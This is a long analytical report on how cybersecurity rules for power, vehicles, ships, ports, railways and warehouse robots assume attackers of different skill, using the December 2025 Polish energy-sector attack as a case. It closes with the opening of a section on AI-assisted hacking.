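On 29 December 2025, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant with almost half a million customers. The fullest account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that handles computer security incidents.

Every affected farm had a firewall that accepted remote logins from the internet without a second factor. The intruders erased most of the evidence, so CERT Polska could not establish exactly how they got in. Some firewalls had gone unpatched for long periods. Companies in this business also commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen login could have given access to many farms. Much of the control equipment behind the firewalls still had its factory passwords. Some controllers could check that new software was genuine, but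 none had the check switched on.

The intruders disabled the equipment that connected the farms to the local grid operators. The operators lost remote control, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska judged that the intruders had enough access to create a risk of interrupted generation, but found that losing all 30 farms would not have affected the stability of the Polish power system at the time. At the large heat and power plant, intruders had collected information for months, and security software stopped their data-wiping program after it had started on more than 100 machines.

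An attack on a second heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents, came to light later. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the intruders reached the plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with its sites. They explored the plant's network for a week before shutting down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The plant's managers at first blamed a contractor who was doing maintenance that day.

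A ranking by megawatts would have rated that wind farm as minor, although the intruders used it to get into a plant that heats a town. CERT Polska's surveys found that the network setting that let them cross between the sites was common in Poland. FERC recognised the same danger when it approved CIP-003-11, which it expects will make it harder for intruders to move from a low-impact system to a more important one.

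AI played a small part at most. CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written much of the file-destroying script used at the manufacturing company. Part of that script contained nonsensical comments, and its method of damaging files was slower than overwriting them. The investigators did not attribute anything at the farms or the heat plants to AI. Some of the destruction at the farms was automated in a simple way. It went through the devices in numerical order and stopped in that part of the network if one attempt failed. The attack therefore provides hardly any evidence about AI, but it is good evidence that somebody can hit 30 small sites in a day. The assumption that attackers strike few sites at once was already doubtful without AI.

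Investigators disagreed about who was responsible. The Slovak security company ESET (2026) attributed the attack with medium confidence to Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, because the destructive software resembled the group's earlier work. The American company Dragos also named Sandworm. CERT Polska considered the similarities too general and instead matched the servers and routers used in the attack to a different group, which The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* describes as linked to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. In July 2026 Britain and the EU sided with CERT Polska and blamed the FSB's Centre 16. *Cyber / Russia*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), mentions sabotage of heat and power plants. Russia has repeatedly denied such operations.

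The dispute makes little difference to the assumed attacker, because both candidates are state groups and would count as SL 4 under the usual reading of IEC 62443. But the farms lacked a second login factor, which the standard already requires at SL 3 for connections from the internet.

Officials also described the danger differently. A Polish minister said the country had come "very close" to a blackout, and the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* put the number who could have lost electricity at 500,000. CERT Polska gives a similar figure, but for heat customers. Its account is more convincing on this point because it draws on the grid operator's assessment and an examination of the damaged equipment.

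### Different equipment and spare power

Owners of small sites can reply that no two are quite alike, because different contractors install different makes of equipment. An attack that works at one farm may therefore fail at the next. In the third case in the table of hours, where the farms use four types of equipment, attacking them takes more work than attacking the large plant.

Variety in equipment only partly protected the Polish farms. They used at least two makes of controller, which the intruders had to disable by different methods. Where an operator's computer had an unfamiliar password, the intruders failed to guess it and the computer survived. But all the farms used the same make of firewall and the same make of device for connecting older equipment to the network. Factory passwords also made the variety easy to overcome, because the intruders did not have to find a new flaw in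 each product. Different equipment with different passwords would have taken them far longer to disable.

Grid reserves are the stronger defence. The continental European grid, which includes Poland, is prepared for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW. Thirty farms would have needed to produce an average of 100 MW each to reach that figure, and CERT Polska's finding suggests that their output was far lower. A simultaneous attack therefore cuts off customers only if it is very large or hits the grid when it is already under strain.

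However, operators plan these reserves around equipment failures, which are not timed to cause the most damage. An attacker could strike again before operators have replaced the reserves they used, or concentrate on a region whose lines cannot bring in enough power from elsewhere. Repairs are also slower when technicians have to replace controllers at 30 sites in the same week.

The new North American rules would have closed some of the gaps that the intruders used in Poland. Monitoring inbound and outbound traffic might have revealed them in December, since they were active at some farms for days or weeks before the attack. The duty to authenticate remote users would have helped less, because the Polish firewalls already required a password and FERC's order does not list multi-factor login among the new requirements. A farm below about 75 MW would usually have had none of these duties.

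## Vehicle standards and the scoring of attack difficulty

Vehicle engineers have to score how much effort an attack would take. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to assess the risk of attacks before they can sell a vehicle, and ISO/SAE 21434 provides the usual method. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and SAE International, an engineers' association, published that standard in August 2021. One of its stated aims is to keep up with "evolving attack methods" (ISO, 2021).

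### Approval of the company and of the vehicle

In Europe and many other places, a manufacturer cannot sell a new model without type approval, an official decision that the model meets the rules. For approval, the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (UNECE, 2025), in the version in force in January 2025, also requires the manufacturer to hold a certificate for its cybersecurity management system. This system covers how the manufacturer finds, rates and treats risks from a model's development until the last vehicle leaves the road. The certificate lasts for up to three years. In the EU, the requirements applied to new vehicle types from July 2022 and to all newly registered vehicles from July 2024 (Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci, *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*).

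An approval authority then examines the documents for each vehicle type and tests a sample of the security measures on a real vehicle. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not done an "exhaustive" risk assessment. The assessment must cover every threat listed in an annex, such as staff abusing their access to a server, as well as any other relevant risk. The annex describes weaknesses and methods of attack, but not how skilled or well funded the attacker is.

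The authority's tests concentrate on the risks that the manufacturer rated high. A low feasibility rating can therefore mean both less protection against an attack and less chance that anyone outside the company tests that protection.

The regulation does not prescribe a scoring method. According to *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2023), UNECE's guidance treats compliance with ISO/SAE 21434 as a good way to meet at least part of the requirements. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under the regulation (UK Vehicle Certification Agency, *Cyber Security and Software Updating*), so they pass security requirements on to the suppliers of brakes, radios and computers.

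### From a truck's brakes to a risk value

The standard's procedure is a threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, explain the steps with an attack on a car's brakes. For a driverless truck, the steps might go like this:

1. Assets: The engineers list what needs protection, here the messages that tell the brake controller what to do. If someone alters them, the truck could brake fully at motorway speed and cause a collision.
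2. Threat scenarios: They describe what could cause this, such as an outsider sending false brake messages.
3. Attack paths: They work out the routes an attacker could take. One starts at the truck's mobile data connection, another at the maintenance socket in the cab.
4. Feasibility: They rate each path from very low to high, according to the effort it takes.
5. Impact: They rate the harm to road users as negligible, moderate, major or severe, separately for safety, money, operation and privacy. A motorway collision is severe for safety.
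6. Risk: A table or formula combines feasibility and impact into a value from 1 to 5.
7. Treatment: The company removes the risky function, adds protection, shares the risk with another party or accepts it.

When several attack paths lead to the same harm, the easiest one determines the risk. Discovering an easier path can therefore raise the risk value even if the others are as hard as before.

The standard does not specify the risk value at which a company must act. Costantino and colleagues warn that two manufacturers could find the same risk in the same part and treat it differently. Regulation 155 limits this freedom somewhat by requiring "proportionate" measures, but the approval authority has to decide what is proportionate.

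### Points for time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment

The most detailed way to rate feasibility is to score the attack potential in points. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, who assess companies against the standard, reproduce its point values in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*. The last column gives invented but plausible estimates for the path through the truck's mobile connection.

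| Factor | Points | Truck example |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 week 0; up to 1 month 1; up to 6 months 4; up to 3 years 10; longer 19 | 6 months: 4 |
| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 | expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 | restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 | easy: 1 |
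| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 | specialised: 4 |
| Total | | 18 |

| Total points | Attack feasibility |
|---|---|
| 0–13 | high |
| 14–19 | medium |
| 20–24 | low |
| 25 or more | very low |

With 18 points, the attack on the truck has medium feasibility.

Elapsed time includes both finding the weakness and carrying out the attack. A proficient attacker is familiar with how the system's security behaves, while an expert also knows attack techniques, tools and cryptography. "Multiple experts" applies only if the attack needs people from different fields. Restricted information passes between companies, such as a manufacturer and its supplier. Confidential information stays inside one company, and only a few people know strictly confidential information. The window of opportunity covers how many vehicles an attacker needs access to and for how long.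 Specialised equipment is fairly easy to obtain, but bespoke equipment has to be specially made.

The scheme comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a method for evaluating the security of IT products. EVITA, a European research project on vehicle networks, used it for cars more than ten years before the vehicle standard appeared. ISO/IEC 18045 rates the effort an attack requires rather than how easy it is, so an attack that requires "high" attack potential has "low" feasibility in the vehicle standard. It also has five bands, including separate ones for totals of 0–9 and 10–13, which the vehicle standard combines into its "high" feasibility rating. An attack can therefore become far easier, with its total falling from 13 to 0, without any change in its rating.

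Published versions of the time scale differ. In their account of EVITA, Abouelnaga and Jakobs give 0 points for up to a day, 1 for a week, 4 for a month, 10 for six months and 19 for anything longer. Their points for the other four factors match the table. On their scale the attack on the truck would score 24, which is low instead of medium. Anyone reopening an old assessment should first check which time scale the analyst used.

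The choice of scale also affects how much a faster attack changes the rating. If the attack on the truck took a week instead of six months, the total in the table would fall from 18 to 14 and the rating would stay at medium. On the EVITA scale, the total would fall from 24 to 15 and the rating would rise from low to medium.

HEAVENS, another method that many vehicle companies use, leaves out elapsed time because its developers consider it a secondary factor. Röttgermann and colleagues compared HEAVENS with the standard's points for all 256 combinations of the other four factors. The ratings agreed in 189 cases, HEAVENS gave a higher feasibility rating in 55 and a lower one in 12, and no pair differed by more than one grade. But they assumed that the points for time equal half the total of the other four. This means a difficult attack always takes a long time, so the comparison does not cover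 attackers who do difficult work quickly.

### Two methods that ignore the attacker's effort

Companies may instead base feasibility on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which software companies use to grade vulnerabilities. The relevant part of CVSS is its exploitability score:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V is the attack vector, or where the attacker has to be. It is 0.2 if the attacker must touch the equipment and rises with distance. C is attack complexity (0.44 if high, 0.77 if low). P reflects the access rights the attacker needs beforehand (0.27 to 0.85), and U depends on whether a user has to do something, such as open a file (0.62 to 0.85). Public databases use CVSS widely, so an engineer can often look up the values for a known vulnerability.

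The simplest method rates feasibility by the attack vector alone. The further away an attacker can be, the higher the rating. The method suits the start of a project, when engineers know little more than which parts will have a radio.

The three methods react differently when attackers change:

| What changes | Attack potential | CVSS | Attack vector alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months' work takes a week | 4 points fewer | no change | no change |
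| A layman can do what took an expert | 6 points fewer | no change | no change |
| Confidential design documents become public | 7 points fewer | usually no change | no change |
| Attackers can reach remotely what they previously had to touch | up to 10 points fewer | higher score | higher rating |

Only the attack potential method records the skill and time an attack needs, which are the factors AI is most likely to change. A company that rates by attack vector already gives remote attacks the highest feasibility, so better attackers cannot make that rating too low. But it gives attacks through the maintenance socket in the cab a low rating, which stays low even if they come to need little skill. With CVSS, an attack that needed an expert in 2021 can keep its score after amateurs learn to do it.

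According to an earlier investigation cited by Costantino and colleagues, the three methods are neither equivalent nor interchangeable, which could lead to misinformed decisions. A manufacturer that receives ratings from ten suppliers therefore needs to know which method each supplier used.

### How far analysts disagree

Analysts choose most of these points by judgement. Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025) concluded in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that six of the seven TARA steps they examined depend on expert opinion.

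Analysts who differ by a single step on two factors can reach very different feasibility ratings. A second analyst of the attack on the truck might think that the attacker needs confidential documents and has only a moderate window of opportunity. This would raise the first analyst's total from 18 to 25 and reduce feasibility to very low. A third might differ from the first by expecting a proficient attacker with standard equipment to manage it, which would give 11 points and high feasibility.

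Such disagreements are probably common, but the evidence comes mainly from professional experience. Grimm and colleagues drew on their own projects and on discussions with practitioners in at least seven automotive companies. They report that most companies use their own version of the method, and that keeping results consistent within and between companies remains a problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, blame biases, subjective assumptions and missed details about components. Röttgermann and colleagues also expect experts to choose different values, and think that no points system can remove the uncertainty.

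Benyahya and colleagues cite a workshop on safety analysis, a related procedure for accidental failures, where the experts' experience and cultural biases influenced the results. This supports the general concern, but it does not show by how many points two analysts usually differ when they score the same attack.

Analysts may also start from different lists of attacks. Ebrahimi, Striessnig and colleagues (2022), in *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles*, call a method repeatable if different experts arrive at the same list of threats. Their software applies fixed rules to a model of the vehicle to find attack paths, so two teams with the same model should get the same paths, though they can still disagree about the model.

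Another remedy is to score attacks that researchers have already carried out, as Pickford, Attale and colleagues did for attacks on vehicle hardware in *Systematic Risk Characterisation of Hardware Threats to Automotive Systems*. An analyst can then look up what equipment and access the researchers needed, which removes some of the guesswork, but only for attacks that have already succeeded.

Yang and colleagues built DefenseWeaver, a system that uses language models to draft the attack paths and ratings. In its developers' own evaluation, it produced better attack trees (diagrams of the possible routes to an attacker's goal) than human experts in six assessments. In four real vehicle projects it identified 11 attack paths that penetration testers then confirmed, and companies including Xiaomi have used it to generate more than 8,200 attack trees. A shared tool of this kind could make ratings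 more uniform and cheaper to update, but its mistakes would affect every company that used it.

### Assurance levels and feasibility targets

ISO/SAE 21434 also describes cybersecurity assurance levels, which determine how thoroughly engineers should work on a part. According to *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2026), the level depends on an attack's impact and vector. At higher levels, engineers use more kinds of tests and test in more depth. One proposal also requires assessors to be more independent as the level rises. Level 1 requires no assessment, level 2 requires an assessor from outside the team, and level 3 requires one from outside the department.

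A new document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, will expand on these assurance levels. Lightman (2025), a co-chair of the project, says in *Overview of PAS 8475* that the draft has three levels, called basic, intermediate and advanced. The levels should depend on stable factors and not directly on risk, which can change over time. This is practical for suppliers, who need to know at the start how much work a part involves. But the level for a truck's brakes stays the same whether an attack takes an expert six months or an amateur a weekend. In this respect assurance levels resemble the impact tiers of the North American grid.

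The same document introduces targeted attack feasibility, the rating an attack should have after engineers add protection. In Lightman's example, a customer buys a component that will sit behind a secure gateway. The customer asks the supplier to reduce the feasibility of attacks on one communication path to medium, and does not have to reveal the design of the rest of the vehicle.

A target like this depends on the attacker as well as the product. A part that meets the target when the supplier delivers it in 2027 could fail to meet it in 2030, even though the part has not changed. The contract would have to specify either a date for the rating, or who repeats the rating and who pays for improvements.

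The concept will have little formal force at first. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, expected it to appear in an annex that gives information but sets no requirements. The working group began the project in November 2022 and hoped to publish in early 2026, but the German standards institute's catalogue entry, *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (DIN, 2026), still lists a draft dated July 2026.

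### When nobody can take the wheel

SAE grades automated vehicles by how much of the driving they do themselves. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself under limited conditions, and a person on board or a remote operator may be able to bring it to a safe stop. A Level 5 vehicle drives itself anywhere and has to reach safety without human help.

Benyahya and colleagues argue that ordinary TARAs neglect this difference. Their version, TARA 2.0, adds the level of automation as a sixth factor in the feasibility rating and scores each factor from 0 to 3. They tried it on the design of a Level 4 vehicle for passengers and goods. Software generated 550 possible threats, which the researchers reduced to 40 scenarios. The feasibility of giving the vehicle a false position was medium at Level 4, but would be high at Level 5, where nobody could intervene.

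It is debatable whether this belongs under feasibility, because the attacker does the same work in both cases and only the chance that it leads to harm changes. EVITA instead rates separately whether a driver could avoid the accident, and uses that rating when it determines the risk. Engineers can then correct the estimate of the attacker's effort later without revisiting the driver rating.

TARA 2.0 has a practical advantage for attacks that already have the highest impact rating. A motorway collision is severe with or without a driver, so under the standard's method only a higher feasibility rating can raise the risk value. The benefit of a human operator is also easy to overestimate, because a remote operator depends on a data connection, and an intruder who controls that connection may be able to shut the operator out.

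### New threats after approval

After a vehicle receives approval, UNECE Regulation 155 still requires the manufacturer to keep the risk assessment current, monitor vehicles on the road for attacks and vulnerabilities, and check whether existing protection works against new threats. If a threat needs a response, the manufacturer must deal with it "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define.

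At least once a year, the manufacturer must report its findings to the authority and confirm that its protection is still effective. The authority can order improvements, and it can withdraw the company's certificate if the response is inadequate. The vehicle type may then lose its approval too. This duty is much stronger than the periodic check in the North American grid rules.

The duty to keep the assessment current presumably also covers a known attack that has become easier, for example because AI now does part of the work. But the regulation does not specify how much easier an attack must become before the manufacturer has to score it again. Grimm and colleagues found that ISO/SAE 21434 mentions updates to threat scenarios only in a side note and is not explicit about updating the other results. They propose a continuous process that would track every TARA and reopen the relevant ratings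 after a software update, a newly discovered weakness or an incident. Their examples do not include a general improvement in attackers' abilities.

It is also unclear how long authorities can enforce these duties. Under the regulation, a vehicle's last phase ends only when no vehicles of that type are still operating. However, GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a request to UNECE's working group for guidance on the legal basis for duties that continue after production ends, and Regulation 155 is one of its examples.

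In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025), who helps lead the joint working group, expected work on the second edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years, so the revised standard would be ready in 2029 at the earliest. The main changes he listed include more guidance on TARAs and at least two worked examples, but no revision of the points. The scope will also stay the same, so the servers that send instructions to a fleet of trucks will remain outside the standard, although Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to consider attacks through them.

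## Ships, ports, railways and warehouses

Outside road transport, freight security rules mostly take their assumed attacker from another standard or leave the choice to the company. Ship and railway rules use the four levels of attacker in IEC 62443. The US rule for ports lists security measures without ranking the attackers they should stop, and two EU laws require manufacturers to match security to risk. A single container can come under all of these rules between the quay and the warehouse.

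### New ships and the casual intruder

Classification societies are private organisations that write technical rules for building ships and then inspect the ships. The main ones belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members apply common minimum requirements. Two of these requirements concern cyberattacks: E26, *Cyber resilience of ships* (2023), covers the ship as a whole, and E27, *Cyber resilience of on-board systems and equipment* (2023), covers each computer system on board, such as the engine controls.

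Both are mandatory for ships with a building contract dated 1 July 2024 or later. They cover passenger ships on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on such voyages, and mobile offshore units. A container ship ordered in June 2024 could therefore enter service in 2027 without meeting either. E26 applies to the systems that propel and steer the ship, supply its power, fight fires, keep water out, navigate and communicate. It also applies to their connections with other networks, such as the crew's or passengers' internet.

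Older ships are covered only by the International Maritime Organization's 2017 resolution, which requires companies to handle cyber risk as part of their safety management. Auditors began checking this in 2021, according to *Frequently asked questions* from DNV, a Norwegian classification society, but there is no official guidance on how to assess the risk. Each company therefore has to decide for itself what kind of attacker to assume.

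E27 lists 30 capabilities for every system and 11 more for systems that connect to a network outside the scope of E26. Each one refers to a requirement in IEC 62443-3-3. Here they are under the seven foundational requirements of that standard:

| Foundational requirement | Every system | Added for outside connections |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | 7 | 6 |
| Use control | 9 | 1 |
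| System integrity | 4 | 4 |
| Data confidentiality | 2 | 0 |
| Restricted data flow | 0 (E26 deals with this) | 0 |
| Timely response to events | 1 | 0 |
| Resource availability | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 11 |

The 30 basic requirements roughly correspond to SL 1. Their headings refer to "casual or coincidental" access, misuse and manipulation, the same wording IEC 62443 uses for its lowest level. DNV's *Cyber Secure class notation* also equates the mandatory level with SL 1.

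Some of the 11 additional requirements come from higher security levels. People who log in from outside need multi-factor authentication, which IEC 62443-3-3 introduces at SL 3, and someone on board must approve the connection. IACS apparently expected deliberate attackers to connect from outside the ship, not from its own network. As usual at SL 1, devices with no outside connection need not identify each other unless they communicate by radio. An intruder who got in through a technician's laptop would have to get past the limits on portable devices and the protection against malicious code, but most of the remaining measures were designed for accidents.

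One of the basic capabilities is useful against any attacker, however skilled. If an attack prevents normal operation, a system must be able to put its outputs into a state the designers chose beforehand: no power, the last known value or a fixed value. Engineers have to decide which state is safest for each piece of equipment, such as a rudder or a fuel pump.

E26 sets the same minimum for every ship in its scope, whatever the risks of its work. Owners need a risk assessment only if they want to exclude a system from the requirements. As with the North American grid tiers, the requirements do not increase for more capable attackers.

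### An optional level for ships at higher risk

Owners who want more can pay for a voluntary notation, an extra entry on the ship's certificate. DNV offers three main levels. The last column below comes from DNV's *Cyber Secure notation level selector app*, which suggests a starting point for different types of ship.

| DNV level | Basis in IEC 62443 | Threat it should withstand | Risk of attack for which DNV suggests it |
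|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Secure | part of SL 1 | use of the most critical vulnerabilities | low: only unintentional attacks |
| Essential | SL 1 | casual or coincidental threats | medium: limited intentional attacks |
| Advanced | SL 3 | intentional attacks with sophisticated means and control-system skills | high: intentional attacks probable |

The middle row is inconsistent because DNV suggests Essential for ships that may face some intentional attacks but describes its protection as suitable for casual or coincidental ones. None of the three main levels corresponds to SL 2, which covers deliberate attackers with simple means. An owner who expects such attackers must accept too little protection, meet the much more demanding Advanced level, or use DNV's plus sign to add systems or raise the level of selected ones, up to SL 4.

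DNV suggests Advanced with the plus sign for ships with systems for autonomous operation. This seems right, since there may be nobody on board who can take over. But the mandatory minimum for such a ship is roughly SL 1, two levels lower.

The French classification society Bureau Veritas lists attackers as one of six factors in likelihood in the contents of its *Rules on Cyber Security for the Classification of Marine Units* (2024). The other five are exposure, connectivity, complexity, users and the human factor.

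### American ports

The US Coast Guard's rule *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025) applies to port facilities, offshore platforms and US-flagged ships that already need a security plan. The Coast Guard estimates that the rule will cost industry and government about $139 million a year in total.

| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| 16 July 2025 | report serious cyber incidents without delay |
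| 12 January 2026, then every year | train everyone who has access to the computer systems |
| 16 July 2027 | appoint a cybersecurity officer, assess the risks and submit a cybersecurity plan for approval |

The Coast Guard asked for comments on giving US-flagged ships two to five more years. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Applicability of MTSA Cybersecurity Requirements for Inactive Vessels* (2026) still uses the July 2027 date. The rule does not cover foreign-flagged ships, which carry most of the containers that reach American ports. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Final Rule* (2025), a notice about the timetable, says the Coast Guard will inspect these ships more closely and may detain them or refuse them entry if their security is poor.

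The required measures are mostly basic. Operators must change factory passwords, separate office and OT networks, and use multi-factor authentication for remotely accessible OT. Where a password change or multi-factor authentication is not feasible, they can use another protection and document it. They must also keep OT off the public internet unless its operation requires the connection. These measures would have addressed two of the main weaknesses at the Polish wind farms. Ports must also hold two drills and an exercise every year. When they renew the plan, which lasts five years, they must commission a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in.

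The rule does not specify which attacker operators should assume. Its introduction mentions "individuals, groups, and adversary nations", which covers almost any attacker, and its duties do not vary with the type of attacker. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Cybersecurity Assessment Initial Scoping and Process* (2026) advises operators to identify the threat sources relevant to them and estimate how likely each is to attack and succeed. The operators of two neighbouring terminals with the same cranes could therefore assume different attackers.

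Critical systems get the strictest treatment. A system is critical if an attack on it could lead to a transportation security incident, such as heavy loss of life or major disruption to transport. Under the guidance, operators should also treat doubtful cases as critical. For example, a cargo-release computer doesn't control machinery, but an intruder could use it to stop containers from leaving the port.

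The Coast Guard narrowed one duty that matters if attackers find new flaws faster. Its original proposal would have required operators to mitigate any unresolved vulnerability. The final rule requires them to repair a flaw or protect against it in another way "without delay" only if the flaw is in a critical system and somebody has already exploited it. This lets a port concentrate on proven dangers. But the duty does not help the first port that an attacker hits with a new method, or any of the ports if the attacker hits twenty in the same night.

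A separate Coast Guard directive from February 2024 comes closer to naming an attacker. It concerns cyber risk in ship-to-shore cranes made by Chinese companies. The worry is presumably that the manufacturer, or a government with influence over it, could misuse its knowledge of the cranes and its access to them, much of which an outsider would need months to obtain.

Murray (2026) reports in *High-tech boardings and old-school threats* that the biggest threats Coast Guard cyber teams found in American ports in 2025 were often as basic as a phishing email, which tricks someone into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. This finding supports the emphasis on logins and training, although a phishing email can come from a teenager or a foreign intelligence service.

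### Railways

European railways have used CLC/TS 50701, a CENELEC technical specification, since July 2021. *CLC/TS 50701:2023* (2023) replaced the first edition. The specification is meant to stop cyberattacks from reducing a railway's reliability, availability, maintainability or safety.

*IEC PT 63452* (Benoliel, 2023), a conference presentation on the railway standards, traces the specification's risk assessment and vector of security levels to IEC 62443. A railway therefore sets its levels zone by zone, as a waterworks does, and might choose SL 3 for the logins in a signalling zone.

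The principles for accepting a risk come from European rail safety rules, which recognise three grounds. A railway can follow an established code of practice, show that its system matches a similar one already in service, or estimate the risk explicitly. Comparison with an existing system works well for accidental failures, since a signal relay fails in much the same ways from one decade to the next, but it works less well for attacks. A railway that copies the security level of a 2019 signalling system also copies its designers' assumptions about the attacker. Of the three methods, only an explicit estimate directly raises the question of whether attackers have become more capable since then.

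An international standard, IEC 63452, will succeed the European specification. DIN's *Railway applications* lists a draft dated July 2026 that still bases its security models and risk assessment on IEC 62443. EU-Rail, the EU partnership designing a common railway architecture, has matched its own security specification to a draft from January 2025. Its *SP SEC Release Note Cybersecurity Specification V1.1* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the expected date for the final standard. If the IEC ever redefines the attackers in IEC 62443, the change will probably reach railways only after another such revision of the railway standard.

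### Warehouse robots and other products

A robot that carries pallets in an EU warehouse comes under two laws. The Machinery Regulation of 2023 is mainly about preventing injuries and applies from 20 January 2027. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers nearly all products with digital parts. Its duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting applies from 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

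Both laws are based on risk management, as VDMA points out, and neither describes a fixed attacker. Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine's control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could create a hazard. What is foreseeable changes with events, so the requirement can become stricter without an amendment. But a manufacturer cannot easily know in advance which attempts count as foreseeable, and an inspector or court may decide only after somebody gets hurt.

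The Cyber Resilience Act requires a level of security appropriate to the risks. The manufacturer assesses those risks and updates the assessment as appropriate during the support period, which is normally at least five years. The Act also sorts products into classes, which determine who checks that the product complies:

| Class | Examples | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | most products, including a typical warehouse robot | the manufacturer |
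| Important, class I | operating systems, routers, network switches | the manufacturer if it fully applies the official standards, otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | firewalls, intrusion detection systems | an outside body |
| Critical | smartcards, smart meter gateways | a European certification scheme if the Commission requires one, otherwise as for class II |

A product's class depends on its main function. In a typical warehouse, the firewall therefore needs an outside check, but the half-tonne robot behind it does not. The Machinery Regulation partly fills this gap by requiring an outside check for machines that use self-learning software for a safety function, such as recognising people and stopping in time.

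Companies still have to decide whom to defend against. VDMA's guide for plant operators describes nine types of hostile attacker, from inexperienced users of ready-made tools to nation states. Employees are among them, and the guide cites a Tesla employee who was offered $1 million in 2020 to put malicious software on the company's network. A warehouse with many temporary workers might take the threat from employees seriously, while the manufacturer of its robots might consider only outsiders. Both could defend their choice under a law that asks for security in proportion to risk.

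### One container from crane to robot

Suppose an automated crane in an American port loads a 28-tonne container onto a new ship. A European train takes it inland, and a robot moves its pallets into a warehouse. (The European port has duties of its own under the EU's NIS2 directive, which also asks for proportionate measures.)

| Step | Rule | Assumed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Automated crane | Coast Guard rule of 2025 | none set; the terminal identifies its own threat sources |
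| Ship ordered after 1 July 2024 | IACS E26 and E27 | casual or accidental misuse, roughly SL 1, with stronger protection for outside connections |
| Train and signalling | CLC/TS 50701, later IEC 63452 | SL 1 to SL 4 for each zone, for example SL 3 |
| Warehouse robot | Machinery Regulation and Cyber Resilience Act | none set; the manufacturer decides what is foreseeable and proportionate |

These companies pass on data along with each container. If an intruder on the ship changes a container's recorded weight from 28 tonnes to 12, the railway may use the false figure to plan its wagons, and the warehouse may use it to choose a robot. The railway's planning system could have strong login security and still accept the figure, because the figure comes from a genuine partner through the proper connection. Checking the data for obvious errors would not help much either, since 12 tonnes is an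 ordinary container weight.

With invented figures, suppose that falsifying the weight takes 200 hours of work at the port, 40 on the ship and 600 at the railway. An attacker who only wants the railway to use a false weight needs the smallest of these:

min(200, 40, 600) = 40 hours

If the railway uses stronger logins to double its own protection to 1,200 hours, the attacker still needs only 40 hours. If it instead weighs each wagon on its own scale, and the scale takes 600 hours to tamper with, as the planning system originally did, the attacker has to falsify both figures and needs 40 + 600 = 640 hours. The scale helps far more than the stronger logins because it does not depend on the attacker assumed for the ship.

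The weakness spreads only through shared data, connections or suppliers. An intruder on the ship's network cannot reach the train's brakes unless somebody has linked the two. In its guidance, the Coast Guard therefore asks ports to include outside networks, cloud software and partners' connections in their assessments. But it does not regulate those partners' networks, so a terminal that finds a weakness in a partner's network can only negotiate with the partner, disconnect or check the data itself.

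## How well AI finds flaws and breaks into ordinary networks

An intruder who wants to stop a crane or open a breaker usually has to get through an office network first. Most of Stage 1 in Assante and Lee's account of an industrial attack happens there. Office networks are also the easiest place for AI to start, because companies everywhere run the same few operating systems and login services. Most of what a model learns about one office network therefore applies to the next, while much less of what it learns about one waterworks applies to another.

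### Three jobs for a human attacker

Breaking into a network can involve three quite different jobs, and few people are good at all of them.

Vulnerability discovery is the search for weaknesses that nobody has reported. A researcher reads source code or feeds a program odd inputs until something breaks. The work takes patience and a good memory for mistakes other programmers have made, and most of it yields nothing.

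Exploit development starts after someone has found a weakness. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, gives the example of a flaw that lets an outsider corrupt a program's memory. The attacker still has to work out the exact input that crashes the program or makes it run the attacker's own code. This requires deep knowledge of one kind of software and the protections around it.

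In a multi-step intrusion, attackers move from the first machine they break into to their target. They have to collect logins, find a route to each new computer, and abandon routes that fail while keeping track of what worked. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes real attacks as chains of dozens of steps that take human experts hours, days or weeks.

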